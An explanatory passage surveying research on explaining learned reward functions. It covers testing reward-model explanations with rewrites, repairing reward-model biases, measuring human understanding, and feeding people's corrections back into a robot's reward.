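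4. For each pair, He and colleagues collect the explanations that passed both tests and an equal number that did not. They then train the small model to make the successful set more likely and the other set less likely.

They tested the result on 300 new pairs, with three explanations for each. The table shows how many explanations passed for FsfairX.

| Source of the explanations | Add test | Remove test | Both tests |
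|---|---|---|---|
| Jiang and colleagues' preset attributes | 27.4% | 28.3% | 21.1% |
| GPT-4o | 45.6% | 43.5% | 35.6% |
| Small model after imitating GPT-4o | 45.0% | 42.5% | 32.3% |
| Small model after learning from the tests | 65.3% | 58.6% | 48.4% |

Imitation training made the small model perform almost as well as its teacher, and training on the test results made it perform much better. The gains were smaller for two other reward models. The best versions reached 41.4 per cent for a small Skywork model and 45.3 per cent for RM-Mistral, compared with 35.0 and 38.1 per cent for GPT-4o.

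### What the passes and failures mean

Just over half of the best explanations for FsfairX fail at least one test, even though any change in the right direction counts as a pass, however small. An explanation unrelated to the reward would pass both tests about a quarter of the time, if each rewrite were equally likely to raise or lower the score. The best result is about twice that.

Many of the explanations that failed probably describe a real difference between the replies, but one that had little effect on the reward. He and colleagues gave a language model each explanation and asked which of the two replies fitted it better. The model picked the higher-scoring reply 91.6 per cent of the time, almost twice the rate at which explanations passed both tests. These failures are hard for a designer to notice, because the explanation accurately describes the replies.

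Other failures may come from the rewriting. RewardExplainer compares each rewrite with the original, without Reber and colleagues' second rewrite. If the rewriter also tidies the text, the reward will tend to rise in both tests. This makes the add test too easy and the remove test too hard, which may be one reason more explanations pass the add test. Requiring explanations to pass both tests gives some protection against false passes, but it may also reject correct explanations with small effects. Two language models gave the rewrites average marks above 9 out of 10, but one of them had also written the rewrites.

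Explanations that pass both tests can also mislead. For the MacBook question, RewardExplainer produced three that passed, all about clarifying the context or describing the object, but none mentions that one reply is right and the other wrong. Adding a description of the laptop's structure to the wrong reply raised its reward by 5.7 points, most of the original gap. The reward may have risen because of the description itself or because the description made the reply more accurate.

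In another example, the task is to solve 2v − 24 + 26 = 0, and the correct answer is −1. RM-Mistral gave 4.8 to a reply that works through several steps and arrives at 24, and 2.4 to a reply that only gives 4. The explanations correctly identify the reward model's preference for a step-by-step solution, but omit that the steps are wrong and that the errors seem to have had little effect on the reward. Like the search for counterfactual trajectories, RewardExplainer looks for what changes the reward, so a designer would have to check separately for qualities that the reward model ignores, for instance by correcting the answer and scoring it again.

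Before acting on an explanation, a designer should therefore run both tests on that particular pair and look at the size of the changes. This takes only two rewrites. Scoring a few neutral paraphrases would also help, by showing how much the reward varies when nothing important has changed.

### Repairing the reward model

He and colleagues also used the explanations to find and correct biases. They took 50 pairs for each reward model and kept an explanation only if it passed both tests and the reward model had disagreed with the human choice. They then used GPT-5.5 to group and filter the remaining explanations, which produced six suspected biases for RM-Mistral: padding, polished language, repeating the user's own details, straying into related topics, assertive wording, and precise statements of uncertainty.

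For each bias, He and colleagues sampled 500 pairs from an existing set of human choices. They left the preferred reply unchanged and had GPT-4o add the bias to the rejected one. To pad the reply "You can expect around 70% accuracy", for instance, GPT-4o might add a second sentence making the same point. It then checked that the preferred reply was still better and did not show the bias itself. For FsfairX, 811 pairs passed. The researchers mixed these with an equal number of ordinary pairs and trained the reward model further, so that it would learn to score the better reply higher even when the worse one had the superficial advantage.

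To check whether any extra data would have worked as well, they trained another copy of each reward model on the same number of pairs, all ordinary. RewardHackBench and JudgeBiasBench test whether a reward model resists superficial or misleading qualities.

| Reward model | Test | Original | Ordinary extra data | Targeted data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FsfairX | RewardHackBench | 70.2 | 74.8 | 77.8 |
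| FsfairX | JudgeBiasBench | 62.6 | 65.1 | 70.4 |
| RM-Mistral | RewardHackBench | 70.2 | 76.2 | 78.7 |
| RM-Mistral | JudgeBiasBench | 69.0 | 70.1 | 74.5 |
| Skywork (small) | RewardHackBench | 76.9 | 77.6 | 78.0 |
| Skywork (small) | JudgeBiasBench | 75.8 | 76.4 | 76.6 |

The targeted data gave the best results every time, but much of the improvement came from extra training of any kind. On RewardHackBench, FsfairX gained 7.6 points in total, and ordinary data alone gave it 4.6. For the small Skywork model, which started from a higher score, the targeted data beat ordinary data by less than half a point on both tests. He et al. give no margins of error for these scores, so differences that small may be due to chance. General judging ability hardly changed. On JudgeBench, a separate test, FsfairX gained 1.7 points, RM-Mistral lost 1.3 and Skywork lost 0.4.

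Most of the suspected biases in RM-Mistral concern style, so it is a little puzzling that the targeted data did slightly worse than ordinary data in the style category of RewardHackBench, for both FsfairX and RM-Mistral. The targeted data did better on faulty reasoning, sycophancy and replies that go off topic. The repair may have made the models more sensitive to substance in general. He and colleagues did not compare their data with pairs built from a list of well-known biases, such as length and flattery. The experiment therefore shows that targeted pairs help, but not that a designer needs RewardExplainer to choose the targets.

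Designers can use less resource-intensive repairs for biases they can already name. *BiasReducer* (2026) edits only the final layer of a reward model, which turns the model's internal activity into a score. It chooses among attributes defined in advance to suit each new dataset. Fein and colleagues correct simple biases with very little labelled data, but they class some other failures as resistant to this kind of edit. Repairing a reward model with any of these methods does not by itself show that a chatbot trained on the repaired reward behaves better.

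### Who decides what counts as a bias

These methods use language models to do work that people might otherwise do. In RewardExplainer, different GPT models write the first explanations, rewrite the replies, grade the results, identify the biases and check the repair data. Wang and colleagues use Claude instead of human judges, though they also removed by hand any candidates that did not seem undesirable to people. Using language models makes large experiments affordable, but Revel and colleagues' results suggest that a judge may share a reward model's bias, in which case it will not detect it.

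Even a perfectly accurate test shows only that a behaviour raises the reward, so someone still has to decide whether it should. That is easy for triple spaces, but one of Wang and colleagues' 17 candidates was suggesting a mental health professional to a distressed user who wants support for a conspiracy theory. People would disagree about whether that is patronising or good advice. Repeating the user's details, one of the biases He and colleagues set out to remove, may be padding in an answer about software but a comfort to someone describing a bereavement. If people disagree about such things as much as they did about respect in Blair and colleagues' study, a filter run by one language model is a poor way to decide which behaviours should be rewarded.

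Jiang, Wang, He and their colleagues report no trial in which people outside their teams used the explanations. These people could take part without learning how a reward model works. A designer could show them a reply before and after a rewrite, tell them that the change raised the score, and ask whether it should have. Nurses might look at replies about medication, for example, and teachers might look at replies to pupils. Their answers could determine which pairs go into the repair data. If they disagree, the designer would know that the reward model may need to treat different users differently.

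## Testing whether people understand the explanation

An explanation can match the reward function exactly and still leave readers with the wrong idea. The waiter may read the table of weights and still believe that the coffee robot steers round laptops, because he or she assumes any sensible robot would. A team can detect such misunderstandings by asking people questions about the reward function and checking their answers against the correct ones.

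### Four measures of understanding

In 2021, Sanneman and Shah proposed four tasks for testing whether people understand the explanation. Two concern the reward's features, and two concern the behaviour it favours. If all rewards are positive, each score ranges from 0 to 1.

| Task | What the person does | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Free description | Describes the reward in their own words, most important feature first | Items shared with the reward / items in either |
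| Picking features | Picks the reward's features from a list | Features in both sets / features in either |
| Choosing between trajectories | Says which trajectory in each pair earns more | Correct answers / number of pairs |
| Demonstrating the best behaviour | Shows the trajectory they expect to earn the most | R(demonstrated) / R(best) |

Suppose the waiter studies the learned weights and then describes the reward as "keep the cup upright, then stay away from people, then stay away from laptops". This description contains six items: three features and three comparisons (upright above person, upright above laptop, person above laptop). The learned reward also contains six: the three features with weights above zero (upright cup, distance from person and closeness to table) and the three comparisons between them. The two lists share three items (the upright cup, the distance from the person,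 and the comparison between those two) out of nine different items in total, so the waiter scores 3/9, or 0.33.

The team then asks the waiter to guide the arm along the path that would earn the most reward. The waiter guides it around the laptop along path B, which earns 0.798. Path A, straight over the laptop, earns the most, at 0.855. The score for the demonstration is 0.798/0.855, or 0.93.

So the waiter has missed the one fault that matters and still gets 0.93. Somebody who had never seen the explanation would probably get the same score, since most people carrying coffee would go round a laptop. The score is high because the learned reward hardly distinguishes the two paths. Sanneman, Tucker and Shah (2024), in *An Information Bottleneck Characterization of the Understanding-Workload Tradeoff in Human-Centered Explainable AI*, use a formula that takes the worst path into account as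 well:

score = 1 − (R(best) − R(demonstrated)) / (R(best) − R(worst))

Path B scores 0.93 if the worst path the arm could take earns 0, but only 0.63 if the worst path earns 0.70. A team should therefore work out what an uninformed person would score in a scene before using that scene as a test.

In *Validating metrics for reward alignment in human-autonomy teaming*, Sanneman and Shah (2023) tested their measures on people. They used factor analysis, a statistical method that looks for groups of scores that rise and fall together. Sanneman reports in the thesis that the scores formed two components, feature alignment and policy alignment. Feature alignment is how closely a person's idea of the features and weights matches the reward. Policy alignment is how closely the behaviour the person would choose matches the behaviour the reward favours.

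The waiter scored poorly on describing the reward but well on demonstrating it, because the wrong reward and the right one lead to paths that earn almost the same. Conversely, a person who recites all four weights correctly may still be unable to work out which path those weights favour. Sanneman and colleagues suspect that this extra step from reward to behaviour is why the behaviour-based measures were less strongly tied to their component than the feature-based ones were to theirs.

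A team therefore needs at least one test of each kind. Feature alignment matters most for the designer, and policy alignment for the laptop's owner. Neither score measures whether the reward is good.

### Describing an agent and predicting it

Anderson, Dodge and colleagues (2019), in *Explaining Reinforcement Learning to Mere Mortals*, had already found a similar split between describing an agent and predicting what it will do. They recruited 124 people at Oregon State University, excluding computer science students and anyone who had taken an AI course. Participants watched an agent play a simple strategy game with 14 decision points. At each one, the agent had to attack something in one of four areas, and participants predicted the attack before seeing it.

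About a quarter of the participants saw no explanation. Others saw saliency maps, bars showing the reward decomposition for each action, or both. At the end, everyone described how the agent made its decisions, and the researchers marked the descriptions against a list of correct points.

People who saw both saliency maps and reward bars gave significantly better descriptions than people who saw neither (p = 0.005). Neither display alone produced a significant improvement. When Anderson and colleagues pooled the groups, people who had seen reward bars did significantly better than people who had not (p = 0.012). The same comparison for saliency maps was not significant (p = 0.086), so the bars probably helped more.

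The bars also exposed a fault. The agent had learned to expect heavy penalties for attacking its own side, even though it did so only when it had no other choice. Eight participants pointed this out, and all eight had seen the bars. But about half of all participants had seen the bars, so most of those who saw them did not mention the fault. A team that puts a zero in a table should expect some readers to overlook it too.

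Participants' predictions did not improve over the session, and no display consistently led to the most accurate ones. When the agent did something counter-intuitive, all four groups sometimes did no better than the 25 per cent expected from guessing. At three decision points, people with both displays were the least accurate and people with no explanation were the most accurate. Some participants with both displays tried to consider everything they had seen, while those without them could use a simple rule, such as expecting the agent to attack the weakest enemy.

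Participants also took longer with both displays than the times for each display alone would suggest. Those with both ran out of time on 17 occasions, compared with 10 for the other three groups combined. At four other decision points, at least three-quarters of the people with no explanation predicted correctly, so an explanation had little room to help. Anderson and colleagues warn that averaging across such different situations cancels out the effects, so a team should look at results scene by scene.

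We can interpret these results only by comparing them with those of a group that got no explanations. *Transparency and Explanation in Deep Reinforcement Learning Neural Networks* (2018) reports that saliency maps helped people predict the moves of an agent playing Pac-Man, but that plain screenshots helped just as much. Without that comparison, the improvement would have seemed to come from the maps.

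### Completeness and workload

Anderson and colleagues gave people more information than some of them could use. Researchers call this burden workload, and usually measure it by asking people to rate a task's demands on the NASA Task Load Index.

Sanneman and Shah (2022), in *An Empirical Study of Reward Explanations With Human-Robot Interaction Applications*, compared a broad range of explanations for rewards with different numbers of features. As the number of features grew, participants' workload rose and their understanding fell. Giving people the reward information directly worked well for any number of features, but giving them all or nearly all of it was associated with higher workload. Grouping features into broader concepts supported understanding better than anything except direct information. For rewards with many features, grouping was also associated with lower workload and better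 ratings from participants.

Sanneman also varied how many tasks people had to do at once and how many robots were involved, and found the same trade-off overall. People who are busy with other tasks have less attention for a long table. Groups were promising, but only when they suited the domain, the situation and the reader. Participants also rated scenarios with more robots more favourably, which suggests that several simple plans may be easier to follow than one complicated one.

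Sanneman and colleagues looked for a way to form suitable groups automatically, using the information bottleneck, a method for compressing data while keeping what helps to predict something else. It chooses groups that maximise

I(Y; Z) − βI(X; Z)

For the coffee robot, X could be a feature, Y its weight and Z the group that contains it. I(Y; Z) is informativeness, the number of bits of information the group gives about the weight. I(X; Z) is complexity, the number of bits the group gives about which feature is meant. If four features are equally likely to come up, one group of four has a complexity of 0 bits, two groups of two have 1 bit, and four groups of one have 2 bits. β sets the penalty for each bit of complexity, so raising it produces fewer groups.

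Sanneman and colleagues evaluate an explanation by its distortion, the average squared error when someone predicts each value from its group. They do this because the number of bits does not measure how wrong a reader's guess will be. The robot's four weights all differ, so splitting the features into any two groups of two gives 1 bit of information about the weight, however poorly the features in each group match. In the table below, the reader assumes each feature has the average weight of its group.

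| Groups | Complexity | Distortion |
|---|---|---|
| All four features together | 0 bits | 0.041 |
| Preventing spills (upright, table) and keeping clear (person, laptop) | 1 bit | 0.031 |
| Matters more (upright, person) and matters less (table, laptop) | 1 bit | 0.011 |
| Four separate features | 2 bits | 0 |

The groups with the most natural names are hardly better than one big group, because each combines a large weight with a small one. Grouping by size of weight cuts the distortion by about two-thirds at the same complexity, but a reader would still guess that the laptop has a weight of 0.075 when it is 0. An error about the laptop adds no more to the distortion than an equal error about the table, so people still have to specify which features must never be grouped with others.

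### Where the link between complexity and workload held

Sanneman and colleagues ran two online surveys, with 51 and 47 participants, to find out whether complexity and distortion predict how people cope. They analysed 45 responses from each survey after removing incomplete or inattentive ones.

In one survey, each square of a five-by-five grid had its own reward, and participants had to find the most rewarding route to a goal. The explanation was a heat map that sorted the squares into one to eight groups. Some maps grouped squares with similar rewards. Others used irrelevant groups, such as vertical strips, so that the researchers could vary distortion without changing complexity. In the other survey, the reward depended on how blue a colour was, and participants planned a route for collecting coloured samples. Each survey included one reward that varied smoothly and one that changed abruptly.

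After each explanation, participants ranked features by importance, demonstrated the best route and rated their workload. The table shows correlations, where −1 or 1 means a perfect relationship and 0 means none.

| Reward | Distortion and feature ranking | Distortion and demonstration | Complexity and workload |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grid, smooth | −0.97 | −0.63 | 0.23 (not significant) |
| Grid, random | −0.83 | −0.68 | 0.53 |
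| Colour, smooth | −0.47 | Weak, not significant | 0.24 (not significant) |
| Colour, jumping | −0.40 | Weak, not significant | 0.18 (not significant) |

Misleading groups were associated with worse feature rankings every time. The link between complexity and workload was less consistent, and taken alone, only the random grid showed it clearly. The link became significant in both surveys when the researchers combined each person's two responses and allowed for some people reporting higher workload than others. In that analysis, each extra bit of complexity was associated with about 34 more points of workload in the grid survey and 39 in the colour survey.

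For demonstrations, the link with distortion was still not statistically significant in the colour survey after this adjustment (p = 0.12). Sanneman and colleagues give two likely reasons. First, some people found the best route by luck, even with a useless explanation. Second, the heat map was separate from the grid where participants planned their route, so they had to look up each colour and apply what they found to the grid. In the grid survey, the heat map covered the same squares they had to cross.

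The second reason suggests that designers could put the explanation where people have to act on it. The coffee robot could show each path's reward on a picture of the table instead of in a separate list. The task itself also takes effort. At zero complexity, the fitted workload was 80 in the grid survey and 156 in the colour survey, a gap about as large as the effect of two extra bits. Different people took the two surveys, so the comparison is rough.

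Sanneman and colleagues suggest setting a maximum acceptable workload, finding the complexity it allows, and then choosing the explanation with the least distortion. However, they fitted straight lines, and they acknowledge that oversimplifying an explanation may make it harder to interpret. They also note that the people who choose the balance between complexity and distortion may not be those who have to read the explanation.

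### A score for people who design rewards

Experts could use help as well. Muslimani, Johnstonbaugh and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Improving Reward Design in RL*, tested whether a single score would help them to choose between rewards. Their Trajectory Alignment Coefficient compares a person's ranking of trajectories with the ranking that a reward gives:

coefficient = (P − Q) / √((P + Q + X₀)(P + Q + Y₀))

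P is the number of pairs on which the two rankings agree, and Q the number on which they disagree. X₀ is the number of pairs tied only in the reward's ranking, and Y₀ the number tied only in the person's. The result runs from −1 for opposite rankings to 1 for identical ones. The calculation requires the person's preferences but not a "true" reward.

The coffee robot has four paths to compare: paths A and B, the earlier wide path, and the earlier short cut. The intended weights rank them B, wide, A, short cut. The learned weights rank them A, B, short cut, wide. The rankings agree on three of the six pairs and disagree on the other three, so the coefficient is 0.

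A reward function with a better score can still have a serious fault. In an example from Muslimani and colleagues, a reward for a self-driving car ranks driving with a 10 per cent chance of a crash above staying parked. It ranks the other five pairs as a sensible person would, so the coefficient is 0.67. The designer has to look at the sixth pair to see that the disagreement is about crashing.

In their study, 11 practitioners used the same hungry-and-thirsty grid world that Booth and colleagues' experts had struggled with. In each round, they reviewed an expert's ranking of 12 trajectories and then chose between two reward functions. Every practitioner worked under three conditions: with only the reward functions, with the coefficient added, and with the coefficient plus a chart of the two rankings.

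| Condition | Chose the reward that trained better policies | Workload (1 to 7) |
|---|---|---|
| Rewards only | 65% | 3.19 |
| With coefficient | 93% | 1.96 |
| With coefficient and chart | 95% | 1.83 |

Both improvements were statistically significant. Given only the rewards, 55 per cent of participants did no better than chance. One wrote that "it is very hard to just look at the reward function and guess". Most participants preferred the condition with the chart, and one explained that it showed exactly which trajectories were out of line.

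These results show that the coefficient helps people choose well, but not that it helps them understand. The "expert" ranking came from the task's measure of success, which also determined the right answers. A participant could therefore do well by picking the higher coefficient without thinking about either reward. Ninety-one per cent said that the coefficient, with or without the chart, had improved their understanding, but the study did not test whether it had.

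In *The Trajectory Alignment Coefficient in Two Acts*, Muslimani, Du and colleagues (2026) gave practitioners the harder job of setting all eight reward weights for a simulated moon lander. Five saw how each reward scored pairs of trajectories that an expert had compared, and the other six also saw the coefficient. The agents trained on their rewards landed on the pad 20 per cent of the time without the coefficient and 63 per cent with it (p = 0.042). With so few people, the size of the benefit is very uncertain (the standard errors are 20 and 18 percentage points). Workload was about 30 per cent lower with the coefficient, but the job was still not quick, since participants adjusted the weights 44 times on average, compared with 50 without it.

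The coefficient is also reliable only with enough comparisons. *Automated Reward Design for Gran Turismo* (2025) used it to predict which rewards would train better racing agents, with preferences supplied by a vision-language model. The predictions were clearly better than guessing only after about 100 preferences. In the simpler grid world, coefficients from 12 well-chosen trajectories closely matched those from 1,200, so the number needed varies widely with the task.

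### A test for the coffee robot

A design team could use these findings to test an explanation before relying on it. The participants should be people like those who will read it, such as waiters and laptop owners, because the designer already knows which feature the learned reward ignores. The team prepares three rewards: the learned one, which ignores the laptop; one that ignores the person; and the intended one, which has no missing feature. Including the intended reward shows whether people have learned to read the explanation or only to say that something is wrong.

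For comparison, the team shows the same paths on video without the explanation. *Explaining Reinforcement Learning Agents Through Counterfactual Action Outcomes* (2023) used two study designs and describes the trade-off. If each person tries only one condition, they can't carry over what they learned from another, but differences between people make the results noisier. If everyone tries every condition, they can compare the explanations directly. A small team will probably want everyone to try both conditions, with a different reward each time and half the group starting with the videos.

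For each reward, the session could run as follows:

1. The participant describes the reward in their own words. This comes first because a list of features would give away the answer.
2. They pick the reward's features from a list that includes the laptop and some decoys, such as the noise of the arm.
3. They predict which path earns more in ten pairs. Some pairs should be easy and others hard, as in *Reasoning about Counterfactuals to Improve Human Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, which tested people at three levels of difficulty.
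4. They draw the best path in scenes where the learned reward and common sense lead to very different scores.
5. They say how confident they are in each answer and fill in the NASA questionnaire, which Merker and colleagues also gave after each condition in their own study.

The team should set the pass mark before anyone takes the test. Someone who guesses will get at least nine of the ten pairs right about 1 per cent of the time, and at least eight about 5 per cent of the time, so nine is a reasonable mark for one person. But if only two of the pairs reveal that the robot ignores the laptop, a person could miss the fault and still get eight, so the team should score those pairs separately and put more of them in the test.

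Different measures need different pass marks. In the grid survey by Sanneman and colleagues, the fitted scores for an explanation with no distortion were 0.35 for ranking features and about 1 for demonstrating the best route. It is simpler to base the main pass mark on the error that the explanation is meant to reveal. For example, at least 18 out of 20 people should notice that the laptop is missing from the learned reward, no more than two should report a missing feature in the intended one, and both results should be better than those obtained with the videos. Small tests are easier to pass by luck. If the explanation works for only 70 per cent of readers, about 4 per cent of tests with 20 people would still reach the mark of 18, while about 15 per cent of tests with ten people would reach the equivalent mark of nine.

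Designers can use the pattern of failures to improve the next version of the explanation. If people describe the reward wrongly, the wording or the groups need work. If they describe it correctly but draw the wrong path, they may need to see the rewards of several paths on a picture of the table. If they get everything right but report a heavy workload, the explanation may work at the designer's desk but take too much effort to use in a busy café.

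People can also feel that they understand when they do not, and their ratings of an explanation will not reveal this. *Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (2022) therefore measured both opinions and performance, and included a comparison group that received no explanation. The clearest warning sign is confidence that exceeds accuracy, such as when a group is 90 per cent sure of its answers but right only 60 per cent of the time. Another is an explanation that raises ratings but not scores. The team could also show a few people the weights of a different reward function, and tell them afterwards. If they rate those weights as just as helpful, the ratings reflect the presentation and not the content.

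A story that fits whatever the robot does is another bad sign. Atrey, Clary and Jensen (2019), in *Exploratory Not Explanatory*, reviewed how researchers used saliency maps and found that the resulting explanations were often subjective and impossible to disprove. Testers can avoid this by asking for a prediction that could fail. If the waiter says that the arm took a wide path to avoid the laptop, the tester asks where the arm will go if the laptop is moved, and then moves it. Under the learned reward, the arm will take the same path as before.

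## Turning what people notice into a corrected reward

A waiter who has noticed the zero beside the laptop can pass that on to the robot in several ways, each of which requires knowing something different.

| Correction | What the person does | What the person must know |
|---|---|---|
| Editing the weights | Changes the laptop's weight from 0 to 0.30 | How large the weight should be |
| Rejecting an explanation | Turns down the list with the zero and picks a better one | Which reasons make sense |
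| Giving new demonstrations | Guides the arm round the laptop | How to do the task well |
| Answering comparisons | Picks path B over path A | Which result they prefer |

If people give conflicting corrections, none of these methods will settle the disagreement, so the group has to do that first.

### Editing the weights

The most direct correction is to type in a new weight. The designer sets the laptop's weight to 0.30 and multiplies the other three by 0.7 so that the weights still sum to 1. This gives 0.385 for an upright cup, 0.21 for distance from the person and 0.105 for closeness to the table, all within 0.02 of the intended weights. Editing works this well here because the teachers had taught the other three features in nearly the right proportions.

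Choosing the weight of 0.30 is the hard part. A weight of 0.10 would already send the arm round the laptop in both choices discussed so far, but it might be too small at a table where the detour is longer. Someone can be certain that coffee should not travel over keyboards without knowing which number expresses that. Even the practitioners who set the weights for Muslimani and colleagues' moon lander adjusted them more than 40 times on average. If the reward is a neural network, there is usually no single number for the laptop, so designers repair the reward models of language models with extra training pairs.

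### Rejecting an explanation

People who cannot supply the right weights may still recognise wrong ones. *Explanation-Guided Reward Alignment* (Mahmud, Saisubramanian and Zilberstein, 2023) presents REVEALE, a method built on this idea. In its example, a self-driving car learned from drivers who always stopped for people walking dogs. At least four rewards fit those drives. The car might have learned to stop for people and ignore dogs, to stop only for people with dogs, to stop for people or dogs, or to stop for any object, even a leaf. If it learned to stop only for people with dogs, it may hit a dog that is out on its own.

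A tester picks a situation from the training data, such as a person crossing with two dogs, and asks for an explanation of its reward. *Verification and Validation of AI Systems Using Explanations* (Mahmud, Saisubramanian and Zilberstein, 2024) gives an illustrative explanation in which the combination of pedestrian and dogs contributes 0.5, the pedestrian alone 0.25, the dogs alone 0.15 and other objects 0.1. The tester can see from the low figure for dogs that the car may not stop for a lone dog, although the data contain no lone dogs and the tester may never have thought of one.

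If the tester rejects the explanation, the system picks another reward that fits the data and explains it too. The tester says which explanation is closer to the right reasoning. The system then rules out every reward whose explanation is more like the worse one than the better one, and presents the most probable remaining reward. The process ends when a reward passes all the tests.

For a weighted sum, Mahmud and colleagues show that each ranking of two random explanations halves the set of possible rewards on average, so seven rankings would remove 99 per cent of it. The coffee robot's weights could still be imprecise, because three of them can vary freely (the fourth follows because they sum to 1) and the remaining 1 per cent could cover about a fifth of the range of each.

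REVEALE was tested on five simulated tasks. In each, the training data lacked some important situation or always showed two features together. The table gives the average reward the system earned in new situations after feedback on two kinds of explanation, gradients and saliency maps. Gradients show how strongly each feature affects the reward and in which direction, whereas the saliency maps in this experiment showed only the strength of the effect.

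| Task | No feedback | Ranked gradients | Ranked saliency maps | Best possible |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Avoid water | −6.33 | 2.00 | 2.00 | 2.00 |
| Stop for people and dogs | −4.19 | −2.01 | −15.6 | −2.00 |
| Avoid lava | −7.72 | −2.50 | −5.50 | −2.50 |
| Choose a safe road | −6.20 | −4.41 | −4.51 | −3.58 |
| Collect coins, avoid enemies | 0.00 | 29.11 | 28.57 | 29.34 |

Ranked gradients brought the system close to the best possible reward in four of the five tasks. More trajectories from the original source did not have this effect. Accuracy stopped improving beyond 128 trajectories for the linear rewards and 1,024 for the neural networks, because the additional ones contained no new kinds of situation.

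Mahmud and colleagues conclude that feedback on any of these explanations improves learning, but in the dog task, feedback on saliency maps made the average reward far worse than no feedback did. The maps correctly showed that dogs mattered but not whether they should raise or lower the reward. A display of the coffee robot's weights should therefore show that more distance from the laptop is good.

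Mahmud and colleagues report no human participants, so it is hard to say how well REVEALE would work with people. They used 64 ranked pairs of explanations for each linear reward and 256 for each neural network, which is a lot for a waiter to rank. In the linear version, as in Shi and Knox's procedure, one mistaken answer can also permanently rule out the right reward. Approval is even riskier because the system treats an approved explanation as exactly right, so a tester who approves a list of weights because it looks about right in effect fixes every weight. In their 2024 paper, Mahmud and colleagues leave it to future work to provide guarantees that allow for testers' mistakes.

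### Correction in both directions

People can also reject a robot's plans instead of its reasons. *In situ bidirectional human-robot value alignment* (Yuan, Gao and colleagues, 2022) describes a game in which three robot scouts had to cross dangerous ground without knowing how much their commander valued speed, exploration, resources and the investigation of suspected bombs. The scouts proposed moves, the commander accepted or rejected each one, and the scouts updated their estimate of the commander's priorities. Yuan and colleagues divided 135 participants into three groups, which received no explanations, brief ones or full ones from the scouts. The average rank correlation between the scouts' estimates and the true priorities was 0.2 with no explanations, 0.4 with brief ones and 0.5 with full ones.

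What the scouts learned did not differ significantly between brief and full explanations, but participants who saw full explanations understood the scouts' estimates better. Yuan and colleagues suggest that the game gave people little chance to use this understanding, because accepting or rejecting three proposals allows only eight replies. The waiter would have the same problem with a robot that had only a "wrong" button. Explanations also made no significant difference to participants' trust in the scouts.

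Sometimes the person has the reward wrong. In *Explanation-based Reward Coaching to Improve Human Performance via Reinforcement Learning* (Tabrez, Agrawal and Hayes, 2019), a robot inferred which part of a task's reward its partner was missing and explained it. The robot played a colour version of Sudoku with 26 participants, one at a time. Eight of ten games ended in failure when the robot only warned people that a move would make the game unsolvable, compared with two of ten when it also explained which rule the move would eventually break. Several people who received only the warning said they did not trust it without a reason.

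Tabrez and colleagues assume that the robot knows the true reward. That is reasonable for Sudoku, but a coffee robot whose reward function has a zero for the laptop would correct a waiter who was right, and a convincing explanation could persuade the waiter to accept the robot's mistake.

### Asking for new demonstrations

New demonstrations can correct the zero only if the teachers pay attention to the laptop this time. In the first of their two 2026 studies, published in May, Merker and colleagues had the robot identify the feature its teachers had neglected, name it, and ask for demonstrations that focus on it.

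Their method relies on the idea that people keep a feature steady when they care about it. Suppose five demonstrations score between 0.88 and 0.92 for an upright cup, but anywhere from 0.2 to 0.9 for distance from the laptop. The laptop is then the obvious suspect. The robot proceeds as follows:

1. A language model removes features that few people would care about, such as distance from a fork. These also vary widely, but asking about them would waste the teacher's time.
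2. The robot measures how much each remaining feature varies across the demonstrations.
3. It compares these figures with simulations of teachers who attended to the feature and teachers who ignored it. This step is necessary because some features naturally vary more than others.
4. It considers every possible set of neglected features (16 sets for four features) and picks the most probable one.
5. It tells the teacher, for example, "I am uncertain about how to handle distance to the laptop", and asks for more demonstrations.
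6. It fits the weights to the old and new demonstrations together, but treats the old ones as good evidence about the features that the teacher had attended to and the new ones as good evidence about the laptop.

A method based on variation may miss features that were never tested in the training scene. If the laptop always sat in a far corner, its distance from the arm would hardly change, and the robot could mistake this for the result of careful teaching.

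Merker and colleagues tested the method by asking 12 participants to guide a real robot arm by hand as it carried a mug. Each participant taught it under three conditions. In one, the robot gave no information before asking for demonstrations. In another, it first showed the path it currently rated best. In the third, an experimenter read out which feature the robot was uncertain about. Under each condition, participants gave three demonstrations for a robot that had learned too little about the person and three for one that had learned too little about the laptop.

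| Before the demonstrations | Change in reward | Workload (out of 100) | Preferred by |
|---|---|---|---|
| No information | −0.018 | 28.1 | 2 people |
| Robot shows its path | −0.016 | 28.3 | 5 people |
| Robot names the feature | +0.021 | 25.6 | 5 people |

The advantage of naming the feature was statistically significant but small. The improvement was about 2 per cent of the gap between the worst and best paths in the test set, which equals 1 on this scale. In the other two conditions, the extra demonstrations made the reward slightly worse. People who had watched the robot's path often misjudged which feature it had got wrong.

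Workload did not differ significantly between the conditions, perhaps because people had to push the same arm through the same movements in each. Opinions were divided. One participant who preferred to see the robot's path said it was easier to make the "smallest perturbation to an existing trajectory" than to start afresh. Another said they had to "think a bit more" when they knew what had confused the robot. A designer could both show the path and name the feature, though the study did not test this.

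### How much the weighting contributed

The gain of 0.021 depended on how the robot interpreted the new demonstrations. When Merker and colleagues gave every demonstration equal weight for all features, the reward in the explanation condition fell by 0.017, about as much as in the other two conditions. When they applied the special weighting to all three conditions, the differences were no longer significant, although the explanation condition still did slightly better.

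The demonstrations suggest why. On average, people who heard that the robot was uncertain about the laptop kept the arm hardly any farther from it than people who heard nothing (0.380 compared with 0.378). The explanation instead changed how consistent their demonstrations were. People became less careful about the features that the robot had not mentioned, so a robot that assumed every part of those demonstrations was intended would learn to give those features less weight. The explanation therefore helped mainly by giving the robot good grounds for deciding which parts of each demonstration to trust. Without it, the robot would have to guess what the person was concentrating on.

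Demonstrations also varied more in the feature the robot had named, with the standard deviation of distance from the laptop rising from 0.062 without information to 0.137 with the explanation. Merker and colleagues found that people had understood the request in two ways. Some kept the arm as far from the laptop as they could, while others tried to show a safe working distance and brought it closer than before. An explanation such as "I don't know how much room to leave around the laptop", with a picture of two possible gaps, would be harder to misread.

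The experiment made the task easier than it would be in a café in two ways. First, the explanation always named the right feature. A real robot would sometimes name the wrong one, direct the teacher's attention to it and then rely on the new demonstrations for the wrong reason. Second, the researchers told participants all four goals and reminded them before each condition. This ensured that everyone cared about the laptop, so the study could not test whether the method can tell neglect from indifference, which was the original problem. Merker and colleagues suggest that the robot could first ask whether the feature matters.

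### Answering comparisons

A calculation shows how much the robot can learn from a single comparison. Suppose the robot considers two possibilities equally likely. Either the laptop matters and the intended weights are right, or the laptop does not matter and the learned weights are right. The robot shows someone path A, which crosses the laptop, and path B, which goes round it.

The intended weights give path B a reward 0.17 higher than path A's, and the learned weights give it one 0.0575 lower. With β = 10, the Bradley-Terry formula predicts that the person will pick B with these probabilities:

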